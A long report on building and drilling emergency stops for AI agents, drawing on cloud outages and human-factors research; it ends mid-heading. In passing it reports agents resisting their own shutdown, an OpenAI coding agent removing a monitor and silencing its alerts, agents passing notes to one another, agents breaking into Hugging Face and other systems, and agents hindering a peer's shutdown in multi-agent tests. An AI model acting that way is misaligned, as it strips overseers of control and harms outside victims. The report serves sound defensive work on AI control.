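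An AI service is vulnerable to the same problem because every machine has to load the model's weights. Suppose 1,000 machines each need a one-terabyte file, and the storage system can deliver a total of 0.1 terabytes a second. Loading them all takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours, whatever the order. If all the machines start together, none is ready until near the end. Starting them 50 at a time makes the first batch ready after 500 seconds, or about eight minutes, so those machines can serve the most urgent users while the rest load.

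Starting everything at once can prevent recovery. After AWS repaired its database at 2:25 a.m., the system that manages its physical servers tried to reconnect to all of them. It had so many to reach that attempts expired before it could finish them, and each expired attempt went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 engineers limited new work and began restarting selected machines to clear the queue, and by 5:28 the system had reconnected to every server.

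Facebook handled its restart better because its staff had practised. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and restoring the load suddenly could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. For years the company had run "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It had never simulated the loss of its entire backbone network, but it says the drills helped engineers bring the load back gradually without another system-wide failure.

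### Emergency code that rarely runs

Cloudflare's second outage, on 5 December 2025, happened because engineers used a kill switch. They were changing a security product and found that an internal testing tool didn't support the change, so they turned the tool off with a switch that disables individual traffic rules. Cloudflare (2025) explains that staff had used the switch several times before and followed the standard procedure, but had never used it on a rule that runs another set of rules.

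The switch correctly skipped the rule. Later code then tried to read the rule's results, which did not exist, and produced an error. The bug had existed for many years. Because the switch takes effect across the whole network within seconds, websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic began returning errors. The outage lasted about 25 minutes.

A kill switch has to act fast, so it can also spread a fault quickly. After the outage, Cloudflare planned to release configuration changes gradually, with an automatic rollback if a stage fails, and noted that near-instant changes are rarely necessary. They are necessary for stopping dangerous agents. A developer can't release an emergency stop gradually, so it has to test the stop beforehand on every kind of workload it may need to end, because a switch that works on a chatbot may fail on a training run.

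Research on other software suggests that this kind of bug is common. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five widely used data systems, all designed to keep working when parts of them failed. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, meaning those in which most or all users lost service or data, the software had detected an ordinary error and then handled it wrongly. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures.

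Yuan and colleagues studied failures that had already happened, so a developer can't use their percentages to estimate how likely a given stop is to fail. The systems they studied were also databases and data-processing tools, not AI services. But the reason for the bugs applies to shutdown code too. Code that handles errors runs only when something else has gone wrong, so users don't find and report its faults as often as they do for code that runs constantly.

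Tests can themselves cause failures. Knight Capital ran a disaster-recovery test with test data on a weekend in October 2011. The following Monday, one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Staff should have a written list of everything to restore after a test, and someone should check that each item has been restored before normal work resumes.

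### Keeping the stop out of the model's reach

Some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. The stop mechanism therefore has to be outside the model's control, so that it works even if the model doesn't cooperate. Instructing an agent to stop when asked doesn't meet this standard, and neither does putting a stop program on a machine where the agent can run commands.

The developer should put the stop in a layer that the agent can't control, such as the scheduler that starts its jobs, the network equipment or the power supply. The agent's credentials should give it no access to the stop's settings or code, or to the accounts that can cancel the stop. This is harder when agents also write the company's infrastructure code, because an agent that can't touch the running stop might still change its next version. One of OpenAI's coding agents removed a monitor in this way while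 moving some code. A person should review every change to the stop before it goes live, and engineers should test the new version by stopping a real job.

### Why two controls can fail together

Developers often add a second control in case the first fails. Suppose an automatic stop and a manual one each fail once in 100 attempts. If the two share nothing, the chance that both fail is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

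Real controls usually share something, such as a login system, a network or a piece of code. If that shared part breaks, both controls fail at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose that a tenth of each control's failures come from a shared cause. The chance of losing both is then the chance of the shared failure plus the chance of two separate ones:

(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.00108, or about 1 in 925

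That is almost 11 times as likely as the first calculation suggests. Adding a third control with the same weakness would improve the odds only to about 1 in 1,000, because the shared cause would remain. Removing the shared part would help far more.

In a physical example from 15 July 2026, a three-millisecond voltage drop on the public grid tripped the breakers on both power feeds to a data centre in the Netherlands, according to Google Cloud (2026). Each feed had a backup generator system, but one of the two failed. Two of the three affected rows of machines switched to the working feed, and the third overloaded a breaker and lost power.

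The same voltage drop knocked out the controller for the cooling system, so the water pumps stopped and didn't restart. The spare cooling system was unavailable because of building work. The room reached 44°C, and many machines shut down or had to be switched off. Staff eventually restored the cooling by switching the pumps from automatic to manual control. The interruption to Google's services lasted 14 hours and 55 minutes.

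Engineers can look for common causes of failure by listing the power, network, DNS, logins, software and people that each control needs. Anything on more than one list is a possible common cause. A monitor built on the same model as the agents it watches may miss the same problems they do, and two people who have to approve a restart may both rely on the same faulty dashboard. The lists will miss some shared dependencies, so engineers should also disable one shared system at a time and check which controls still work. Cutting the power on site can be a separate last resort, but only if staff can open the doors when the network is down.

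## What human operators still have to do

OpenAI's stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. An automatic emergency stop would be valuable when harm spreads quickly, but people still have to decide when it should trigger, notice when it fails, and deal with what happens afterwards.

### The case for taking people out of the decision

Agents work faster than people can read. Suppose each agent takes one action every ten seconds, and a responder needs 20 minutes to wake up, log in and understand an alert. In that time, one agent would take 120 actions, and 700 agents, about as many as attacked Hugging Face, would take 84,000.

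Night staffing is also expensive. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one responder awake at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before accounting for holidays and illness. OpenAI pages three teams for its most serious alerts, and keeping one member of each awake would take about 13 people. Letting staff sleep near a phone is cheaper but adds minutes to every response.

Operators may hesitate to stop a system even when they are awake. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue. An automatic trigger would have ended it without anyone having to weigh the lost work.

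Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, studied people who run industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, she recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Some faults, such as those in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, develop within seconds, and for these she considers a reliable automatic response necessary whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the plant.

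By that standard, a developer should automate the stop for any evaluation that could do serious harm before a responder can act. Bainbridge objects to the further belief that operators matter less once the automation is in place.

### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but the designers' own mistakes can become a major source of trouble. Designers can also automate only the tasks they know how to specify. Operators are left with the rest, which may be an odd collection of tasks that nobody has designed as a job. Mostly they have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

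Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots, has to correct, and then can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from the last correction. An engineer who hasn't ended a cluster's jobs by hand for a year could similarly struggle to tell whether machines are disappearing from the dashboard because of the attack or a mistyped command.

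Operators also forget how the process works. Bainbridge explains that people retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and that classroom teaching without practice doesn't last. Early automated plants benefited from supervisors who had once run the process by hand, but later supervisors would not have that experience. AI developers may face the same problem as coding agents take over more of their infrastructure work.

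Even a skilled operator needs time to find out what is happening. At plants without automation, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. If a responder needs as long as the operators Bainbridge described, at most 15 of the 30 minutes in OpenAI's rule remain for the decision. A careful person will often still be unsure when the time runs out, which is a good reason to make stopping the default.

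Watching the automation is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Making operators write down readings is a traditional remedy, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. The system therefore needs an alarm, and someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. When one of OpenAI's coding agents emptied the recipient lists for a monitor's alerts, responders would have received no alerts from it, just as if nothing were wrong.

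If a company installed a computer because it decides faster than people can and takes more into account, operators also can't check its decisions as it makes them. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to offices where AI agents do the work and a person is supposed to watch and step in.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely intervene. For example, if an automatic stop fails twice a year and 12 responders share the duty equally, each will face a failure about once every six years.

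She bases her argument on research on industrial plants and cockpits, and doesn't measure how much worse people become at taking over. Researchers have since tried to measure this in experiments.

### What the experiments found

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. When the program failed, people took longer to decide, and this delay was associated with poor situation awareness, or a poor grasp of what was going on. The amount of awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept while the program worked.

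A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments comparing different amounts of automation found that more automation helps people while everything works, but they do worse when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

The meta-analysis measured the pattern with rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1; +1 would mean that performance improved with every increase in automation. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments), −0.34 for performance when people had to take over after a failure (nine experiments), and −0.29 for situation awareness (11 experiments).

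The effect was much stronger when the automation went beyond analysing information and also chose what to do. In the experiments where it did so, the correlation for taking over fell to −0.90, but this appears to rest on only two experiments, because the others did not test what happened when people had to take over.

Most of the evidence also comes from students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used other participants. More automation improved routine performance in one of those four, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. Only one of the four, which used air-traffic controllers, tested how people coped after the automation failed, and it found that more automation had no effect.

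In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The operators used a computerised system that helped them carry out procedures. They handled faults about equally well at every level of automation, and one measure of their situation awareness improved as automation increased.

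Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a fair test because the fault was in a valve at the simulated plant, while the computerised system kept working. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment might also have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether the lumberjack effect applies to professionals doing complex work.

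An AI developer could face either kind of emergency. If agents misbehave and the automatic stop works, responders are in a similar position to the nuclear operators, whose performance did not seem to suffer from extra automation. On 20 September 2026, agents misbehaved and the automatic stop failed. The evidence that automation makes people worse at handling that kind of failure comes mostly from students, so a developer can't use it to predict how slowly its own responders will react, but it can time them to find out.

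People who trust automation too much tend either to fail to act because it raised no alarm or to follow its advice without checking. A responder who believes that software has already stopped a training run may fail to act even after an alert, as may have happened on 20 September. The alert screen should therefore show whether the stop has worked, for example "940 of 1,000 jobs ended", and not just that the system has sent the command.

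Slides published by NASA recommend this kind of openness to keep the benefits of automation while improving people's response to failures. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* that openness helped operators when the automation controlled individual components, but they could not repeat the result with automation that carried out whole procedures. They advise caution about software that acts as an agent.

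Drivers who supervise partly automated cars offer another comparison. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe the earlier research as mixed, with some studies finding that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on. Unlike a driver, who is already in front of the road, an on-call responder may be asleep when an agent first misbehaves.

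### Alert fatigue and the loss of practice

In the earlier example of a developer with 100,000 agent sessions a day, the monitor raises about 101 alerts daily, of which fewer than one is real. A responder who spends half an hour on each alert gets through 16 in a shift and sees a real one about once every seven shifts. A responder who dismissed every alert unread would look efficient and be right 99% of the time.

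That experience causes alert fatigue, and adding more alarms can make it worse. Bainbridge warns that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators, but accepts that a rare event needs an alarm, and perhaps a second alarm to check the first.

If the developer runs ten times as many sessions without improving its monitor, it will need more than 60 people a day to review the alerts. It is likely to raise the alert threshold long before it hires that many, and some real incidents will then go unreported.

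A second automated check that removes most of the false alarms is a better solution, but it also gives operators less practice. Bainbridge observes that operators who deal with frequent alarms gain a lot of experience of the process in their normal work. A team that goes from 100 alerts a day to ten loses much of that experience, so it should spend some of the saved time practising on real systems or realistic simulations.

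### The tasks that remain

A fully automatic stop still leaves people with at least six tasks.

| Task | Why it needs a person | How software can help |
|---|---|---|
| Set the thresholds | Someone has to weigh possible harm to outsiders against lost work | Show how a proposed threshold would have performed in past incidents |
| Maintain the stop | Engineers keep adding kinds of workload that it was not designed for | Send test alerts and list jobs that the stop can't reach |
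| Recognise an event that nobody foresaw | No trigger describes it | Collect unusual activity for review |
| Deal with outside parties | Victims, customers and officials need someone who can answer questions and make promises | Record which outside systems the agents used |
| Approve the restart | Someone has to judge whether the cause is gone | Repeat the same test before and after the repair |
| Override a stop | In rare cases stopping does more harm than continuing | Record the reason and end the override after a fixed time |

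Unforeseen events are the hardest to prepare for. A trigger designed to catch stolen passwords would not have fired on the notes that OpenAI's agents left one another in May 2026. Someone had to realise that communication between agents could matter and then tell the people who could stop the work.

Written procedures help, but they can't cover every fault. Bainbridge finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't apply. Operators can't rehearse a fault that nobody has imagined, so she recommends training them in general problem-solving. Trainers can also have them practice on a rare fault that the trainers know about but the operators don't.

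Working with outside parties can take much longer than stopping the system. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July for the Hugging Face attack, a day after it found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Axios reports that the agents also entered an account at another service and systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the company's search for outsiders whose publicly exposed passwords or keys the agents had used in the attack.

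OpenAI (2026) said at the time that it also had to coordinate its outside reviewers while a committee oversaw the investigation. The technical report appeared on 26 August, 37 days after the company traced the attack to its own agents. Stopping the agents instantly on 19 July would not have spared staff most of this work, because the agents had already broken into Hugging Face.

Overriding a stop is rarely sensible for an internal evaluation, but it may be for a public model that hospitals or emergency services use. People may be tempted to override at the wrong time. Bainbridge cites research in which people let a computer assign most of the work when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. Responders are busiest during an incident and have the least time then to check whether an override is wise. Developers should therefore require a second person to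 approve any override.

### Reactors and stock exchanges

Nuclear plants combine an automatic stop with a human decision to restart. If instruments detect a dangerous condition, the protection system inserts control rods without needing operators' approval, ending the chain reaction within seconds. In the United States, a plant that exceeds one of its safety limits must stay shut down until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorises it to resume.

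A reactor also shows why operators still have work to do after a shutdown. The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends, at first about 6% of full power, so the plant has to keep cooling it. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds of the first fault. A valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and thought the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

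The automatic stop worked at Three Mile Island, but what people did next made the accident much worse. Stolen credentials and scheduled jobs can also cause harm after every agent has stopped, so responders need instruments that show what is still active and enough knowledge of the system to interpret them.

Stock exchanges automate the restart as well. Except late in the afternoon, American exchanges halt share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. After a 15-minute halt, trading can resume without anyone certifying that the cause of the fall has gone.

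A timed halt works for an exchange because it gives investors time to think and change their orders before trading resumes. Agents restarted after 15 minutes with the same weights and task would probably do the same thing again, as OpenAI's agents did after the longer stop in early July. AI developers should require a person to approve the restart, as with the reactor.

Exchanges publish the limits in advance and apply them to everyone, a practice worth copying. When a limit halts the market, no individual has to explain why they stopped it.

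### Pressure to keep going

A responder who stops work on weak evidence has to explain the decision. In the example with 101 alerts a day, a person who stopped work at every alert would make roughly 110 mistaken stops for each correct one. Each mistaken stop would visibly disrupt work and delay a colleague, while the correct one might leave no evidence that it was needed, because the harm never happened.

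A release date adds to the pressure. Losing two hours may hardly matter at the start of a three-month training run, but it can delay a launch if the final tests are due that evening. The evidence in the alert may be identical in both cases. A rule that sets the standard for stopping should therefore be in place before the launch date is close.

Unclear authority also causes delay. A responder who isn't sure they are allowed to stop a project will look for someone who clearly has the authority, and finding them at 5 a.m. on a Sunday may take an hour.

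Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether any of these pressures affected the decision of 27 June. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The on-call staff may have worried about the consequences of stopping, or misjudged the danger. Companies should ask responders to record their reasons at the time, because these two problems need different remedies.

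Staff may also resist automation when nobody is watching. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the operators went back to running the process by hand at night unless a manager was there. Researchers who lose several nights' work to false alarms could similarly be tempted to disable a trigger. A developer should take complaints about needless stops seriously, but should not let the team that a trigger interrupts change it.

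### How far a default stop solves the problem

Making the stop the default is the best way to deal with many of these problems, because anyone who objects to stopping then has to justify continuing. The person on duty can also point to the rule if a colleague objects.

A hypothetical set of 120 real incidents shows how much this could help. Suppose the monitor rates 20 of them too low to page anyone. The other 100 produce serious alerts, with these results:

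| What happens after the alert | Incidents | A person has to order the stop | Stop by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers | 30 | Work continues | Work stops |
| The responder is still unsure at the deadline | 30 | Work continues | Work stops |
| The responder recognises the danger | 30 | Work stops | Work stops |
| The responder wrongly declares the alert false | 10 | Work continues | Work continues |

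Changing the default raises the number of incidents stopped promptly from 30 to 90, or from 25% to 75% of all incidents. It does not help with the 10 alerts that a responder wrongly clears or the 20 incidents that never reach a responder. The calculation also holds only if the stop is truly automatic and works. OpenAI's stop did not work on 20 September.

Pressure can also shift to the decisions people still make. A team that can't ignore a serious alert may ask for a higher threshold or a lower severity rating, or argue for a quick restart. A responder who used to hesitate to stop the work may become too willing to dismiss an alert as false. These choices attract less attention than an open refusal to stop, and some happen weeks before an incident.

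Someone with no stake in the release should regularly review a sample of cleared alerts, along with some that the monitor rated as minor. Nearly all cleared alerts are false alarms, so even if a responder wrongly clears 10% of real alerts, a reviewer who checks only 20 cleared alerts a month will seldom find a mistake. The sample should therefore favour alerts that the responder cleared very quickly, without giving a clear reason, or on the day of a deadline.

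## Designing and running a drill

Responders may go years without facing a failed automatic stop, and drills let them practice in the meantime. Drills also give the developer a dated record of who stopped what and how long it took. That record is useful only if the drill involves the systems responders would have to stop in an emergency and is hard enough that they could fail.

### Kinds of rehearsal

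| Rehearsal | What happens | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist review | Someone reads the procedure and checks the names, phone numbers and permissions | Missing steps and staff who have left | Whether anyone can follow it under pressure |
| Tabletop exercise | Staff talk through a scenario without touching live systems | Confusion about who decides | Whether any command works |
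| Test of one function | Engineers try one part, such as paging the night responder or ending a job | Whether that part works, and how fast | Whether the parts work together |
| Live drill | Staff carry out the real procedure on real systems | How long the whole response takes | How staff do when they aren't expecting it |
| Unannounced drill | The same, but responders don't know the date | Whether an ordinary shift can cope | How staff would handle a different emergency |
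| Fault injection | Software breaks a chosen part on purpose, often many times | Whether the rest of the system copes | The effect of faults that nobody thought to inject |

NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) is older than today's AI systems but still useful. It recommends training people first, then holding exercises to check the plan and people's roles, and only then testing the systems.

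A tabletop exercise lasts two to eight hours and needs little more than a room and someone to lead the discussion. Grance and colleagues advise holding separate sessions for senior managers and operators first, then a joint one. At an AI developer, the managers might discuss who can withdraw a public model at night, while the engineers discuss how to find every copy of it.

The managers' session may matter more than it seems. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a paper by Oren Perez, who found no usable stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 AI incidents. He judged that the missing element was legal, not technical, in four out of five of those cases. His figures depend on how he classified the incidents, but a developer can check inexpensively whether it has the same problem by running a tabletop exercise.

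Role-play makes the discussion more realistic. *Wheel of misfortune incident rehearsal for GOV.UK PaaS* (2021) describes how a British government team that hosts public services chose its scenarios. The technical lead listed ways the platform could fail, how to fix each one and whom it would affect, so that the team could practise the most important failures. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* describes re-creating past incidents as one method used at Google, where the "wheel of misfortune" began. An AI developer could give its responders the facts that OpenAI's staff had on 27 June 2026 and ask whether they would stop the evaluation.

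### What Google and Netflix learned by breaking things

Google has run Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT) since 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes it as an annual, multi-day event in which staff break live systems across the company and keep key experts and managers from helping.

One drill simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in California by taking down a data centre and disconnecting the main campus. Some teams tried to move their services to their own workstations, which were on the disconnected campus. Offices elsewhere had to take over on-call duty, but redirecting the alerts to them depended on a system that was down.

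The company also had an emergency communications plan. In the first drill, only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40. A checklist review would probably have missed both problems, because the plan existed and the phone number was correct.

Staff at a data centre running on backup generators had to buy diesel without the usual approvers. They didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

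Netflix runs smaller experiments far more often. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) explains how the company checks whether viewers can still watch films when a minor service fails, such as the one that remembers where they stopped. Software picks 1% of users at random and makes the service fail for them. It compares them with another 1%, for whom the service works normally. If films start equally often in both groups, viewers can watch films without the service.

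Netflix runs its experiments only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., when engineers are likely to be at work. Together, the experiments can affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region. The company's usual measurements are about five minutes old, so the software also counts successful film starts every second and ends an experiment early if it is hurting too many customers.

An AI developer could rehearse a rollback in the same way. It would send 1% of users to the previous model, keep another 1% on the current model for comparison, and watch for errors and complaints. Engineers would soon learn whether the old version still loads and works with the current tools, but not whether they have enough machines to move everyone, so they should also roll back a whole region occasionally.

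A system can pass an experiment like this and still have problems that the experiment missed. Netflix found that it could cope when a particular service returned errors. It also had an incident in which none of that service's machines appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them, a fault the experiment hadn't imitated. Basiri and colleagues add that a problem affecting only one brand of television may hardly change the overall figures. A rollback that breaks the tools of a few small customers could escape notice for the same reason.

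### Planning the drill

A live drill needs more preparation than a tabletop exercise. Grance and colleagues suggest starting about a month ahead for a test of one component and several months ahead for a test of everything that supports a large plan. The work has nine steps:

1. **Choose the claim to test.** "We can shut down our agents" is too vague. A useful claim names the agents, the staff and the time allowed.
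2. **Write the scenario and its timed messages.** Keep the scenario short, because participants tend to pick a long one apart. For each message, write down when it arrives, who sends it, who receives it and what the recipient should do.
3. **Set the pass criteria.** Do this before the drill, so that nobody can relax them afterwards.
4. **Limit the possible damage.** Use harmless agents, and decide which systems the drill must not touch.
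5. **Appoint someone who can abort.** Grance and colleagues would let any member of the test team end a test immediately if safety or security is at stake.
6. **Run it.** Observers should record what happens without helping.
7. **Measure each link of the chain.** Record separately the time staff take to detect, decide, act and verify.
8. **Repair what failed.** Hold a discussion straight after the drill, then give each repair an owner and a date.
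9. **Repeat.** Test the repairs first, then run the whole drill again with changed details.

People who know the script shouldn't be responders. The drill team also needs people to play outsiders, such as customers or officials, so that responders don't contact real ones by mistake.

### A worked drill at 3 a.m.

Suppose a developer runs cyber evaluations in a closed network. It wants to test whether its night staff can stop every agent in an evaluation within an hour of the first one leaving the permitted network, even if the automatic stop fails, and can show that nothing is still running.

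The drill team starts 200 agents with the evaluation's usual settings, a harmless task and credentials that open only dummy accounts. At 03:00 the agents begin contacting an outside server that belongs to the developer. The team has switched off the automatic stop for these jobs only, to imitate OpenAI's failure of 20 September 2026. The drill uses the same monitor, paging system, scheduler and manual stop command that staff would use in an emergency.

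The team also prepares three surprises:

- **An unlisted agent.** It runs in a partner's data centre, outside the scheduler, on a retrained variant of the model with a different name. It handles almost no traffic, much like the last checkpoint that OpenAI found in July.
- **A scheduled task.** It will try to start ten more agents at 04:10.
- **Bystanders.** Fifty jobs from another project share the same machines and should keep running.

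Responders have to stop 201 agents in all. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this kind of test a "stand-down drill" and argues that it must involve agents working as a team. Some evidence supports this. In a study of 17 models reported by Financial Express, agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The experiments took place in controlled environments, so the rates may be quite different in a real company, but a developer that only stops one agent at a time would never see this behaviour.

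The monitor should page the security responder and the infrastructure engineer on duty by 03:05. If neither acknowledges the page by 03:10, software pages their deputies and the incident commander. The head of the evaluation receives a notice but can't cancel the alert. Either person on duty can order the stop without asking for permission.

At 03:08, a member of the drill team phones the responder, posing as the head of the evaluation. The caller claims that the traffic is a known false alarm and that the results are due that morning. The responder should ask for evidence and keep working. The first time someone tries to end the jobs, the drill team blocks their usual login, so they have to use the emergency route.

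**Time limits.** The limits for the four links add up to one hour. The last column gives an invented result for the first attempt.

| Link | What has to happen | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The monitor notices the traffic and pages the staff on duty | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Decide | A responder orders the stop | 15 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Act | Staff block new launches, end the 200 listed jobs, revoke the credentials and cut the outside connection | 10 minutes | 9 minutes |
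| Verify | Staff find and end anything not on the list, then record that the stop is complete | 30 minutes | 18 minutes, with the unlisted agent still running |

To check that the shutdown is complete, responders should compare the scheduler's records with network traffic and with the logs of which machines have read the weights. The drill team already knows whether the unlisted agent is still running, because the agent sends the team a signal every ten seconds until it stops. The team also tries the revoked credentials and waits until 04:30 to see whether the scheduled task starts any agents.

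Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* cites guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to cut the links between agents and the machines running their models, as well as stopping the agents' own processes. The drill team should therefore check that the model is no longer receiving requests from any of the 201 agents, since a dashboard showing no activity isn't enough evidence of a shutdown.

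**What counts as failure.** The drill fails if any of these happens:

- Staff or software exceed the limit for any link, even if the total is under an hour.
- Any of the 201 agents is still running at 04:00, or a new one starts before 04:30.
- A revoked credential still works.
- Staff record that the stop is complete while an agent is still running.
- Someone who knows the script helps the responders.

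A false report of completion is the most serious failure, because in a real incident people would stop looking for agents that are still running. Ending the 50 bystander jobs is a separate fault to repair, but a stop that is too broad is usually safer than one that misses an agent. If a real emergency interrupts the drill, the team should record it as having no result, not as a pass.

In the invented example, the first attempt took 54 minutes, within the one-hour limit, but failed. The responder spent too long waiting for the head of the evaluation to send evidence, and the staff checked the shutdown against the scheduler's list, which didn't include the extra agent. The developer could change the instructions so that responders stop the work before discussing the evidence, and require a search of the weight-access logs. It should test both changes within a week. The next full drill should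 hide an agent somewhere other than the partner's data centre, because staff will remember to look there.

Finding one planted agent is also weak evidence that staff can find others. Staff who miss one unlisted agent in five will still find a single planted agent in 80% of drills. If the team plants five agents and the misses are independent, staff will miss at least one in 67% of drills (1 − 0.8⁵).

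**Aborting.** One member of the drill team is assigned only to watch for trouble and end the drill if an agent contacts anything except the developer's own server, live services begin to degrade, or a real alert requires the same staff. The abort command ends all 201 agents by a separate route, cancels the scheduled task, and restores the automatic stop and the blocked login. The team tests the abort command the afternoon before the drill. Every agent is also set to expire at 05:00. Another responder stays on duty for real alerts.

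A developer should run the drill during the day before trying it at night. Netflix's practice of running experiments only during office hours makes sense for routine ones, but a daytime drill can't show how long a sleeping responder takes to answer. The people who can abort the night drill should be awake from the start, even though the responders may be asleep.

The drill can end with a decision about whether to restart. At 04:30 someone tells the incident commander that engineers have fixed the network and asks to resume the evaluation. The commander should refuse until someone can explain why the agents left the network. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly argues that in much larger emergencies, lifting containment before removing the threat recreates the original danger.

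Gruetzemacher also separates accidental loss of control from cases in which an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to contain it. The 200 harmless agents test the accidental kind reasonably well, but unlike a hostile system, they don't adapt when responders act. A later drill could simulate a hostile system more closely by having security staff secretly control some agents and try to keep them running.

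### How often to test

Suppose hidden faults arise in the stop mechanism at an average rate of λ a year. Engineers test it every T years, find any fault and repair it immediately. A fault is equally likely to arise at any point between two tests, so it stays hidden for half the interval on average. The mechanism is therefore broken for about this share of the time:

λ × T ÷ 2

This works well when λT is small. Otherwise it is slightly too high, because it counts some time twice when a fault arises in a mechanism that is already broken. If faults arise independently and at a constant rate, the exact share is:

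1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT)

With one fault every two years on average, λ is 0.5. The table shows the effect of testing more often.

| Tests | λT ÷ 2 | Exact share of time broken |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 25% | 21% |
| Quarterly | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Monthly | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Weekly | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In 2006, according to Grance and colleagues, US federal agencies had to exercise or test their contingency plans at least once a year. At that rate, the mechanism in the example would be broken a fifth of the time. Testing quarterly would eliminate most of that time. Testing monthly would take eight more tests a year and reduce it by only four more percentage points, so it makes sense to run the full drill quarterly and have software test the individual parts weekly or daily.

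The real figures will be worse if the assumptions fail. If each repair takes a month, the share under quarterly testing rises from 6% to about 10%. A drill also can't find every kind of fault. If it misses a fifth of faults, the missed ones arise at a rate of 0.1 a year and nobody repairs them. After three years there is a 26% chance that at least one is present, however often staff repeat the same drill, so changing the scenario would help more.

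Many faults follow a change to the system, so faults don't arise at a constant rate either. Grance and colleagues recommend holding exercises after changes to the organisation or its plans, and testing more often when staff turnover is high. A developer that moves its agents to a new scheduler should test the stop procedure that day, even if the quarterly drill was last week.

### How little a few passes prove

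If each drill has the same chance p of failing, and the results are independent, the chance of passing n drills in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Drills without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 299 | 1% |

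After ten successful drills, a developer still can't confidently rule out a stop that fails 25% of the time, because such a stop would pass ten drills in a row in about 6% of cases. The true failure rate may be much lower. At one drill every three months, 30 successful drills would take seven and a half years, and by then the developer will probably have replaced most of the systems it tested at the start.

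The calculation also assumes that every drill is as hard as a real emergency and that the team recognises a failure when it happens. A 26% bound from ten announced drills on weekday afternoons doesn't apply to an unexpected alert at night. Ten drills with the same script aren't independent, because the staff learn the answers.

Automated tests can repeat a single step of the procedure more often than drills can. If software starts one harmless job each day and ends it with the emergency command, a year without failures gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.8% on the command's failure rate. These tests provide no evidence about whether a responder would use the command, or whether it would work on 1,000 jobs at once.

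A failed drill is usually more informative than a successful one because it proves that a fault exists and often shows engineers where it is. A single pass rules out almost nothing, so a developer should judge its drills partly by the faults they find.

### Cost, damage and theatre

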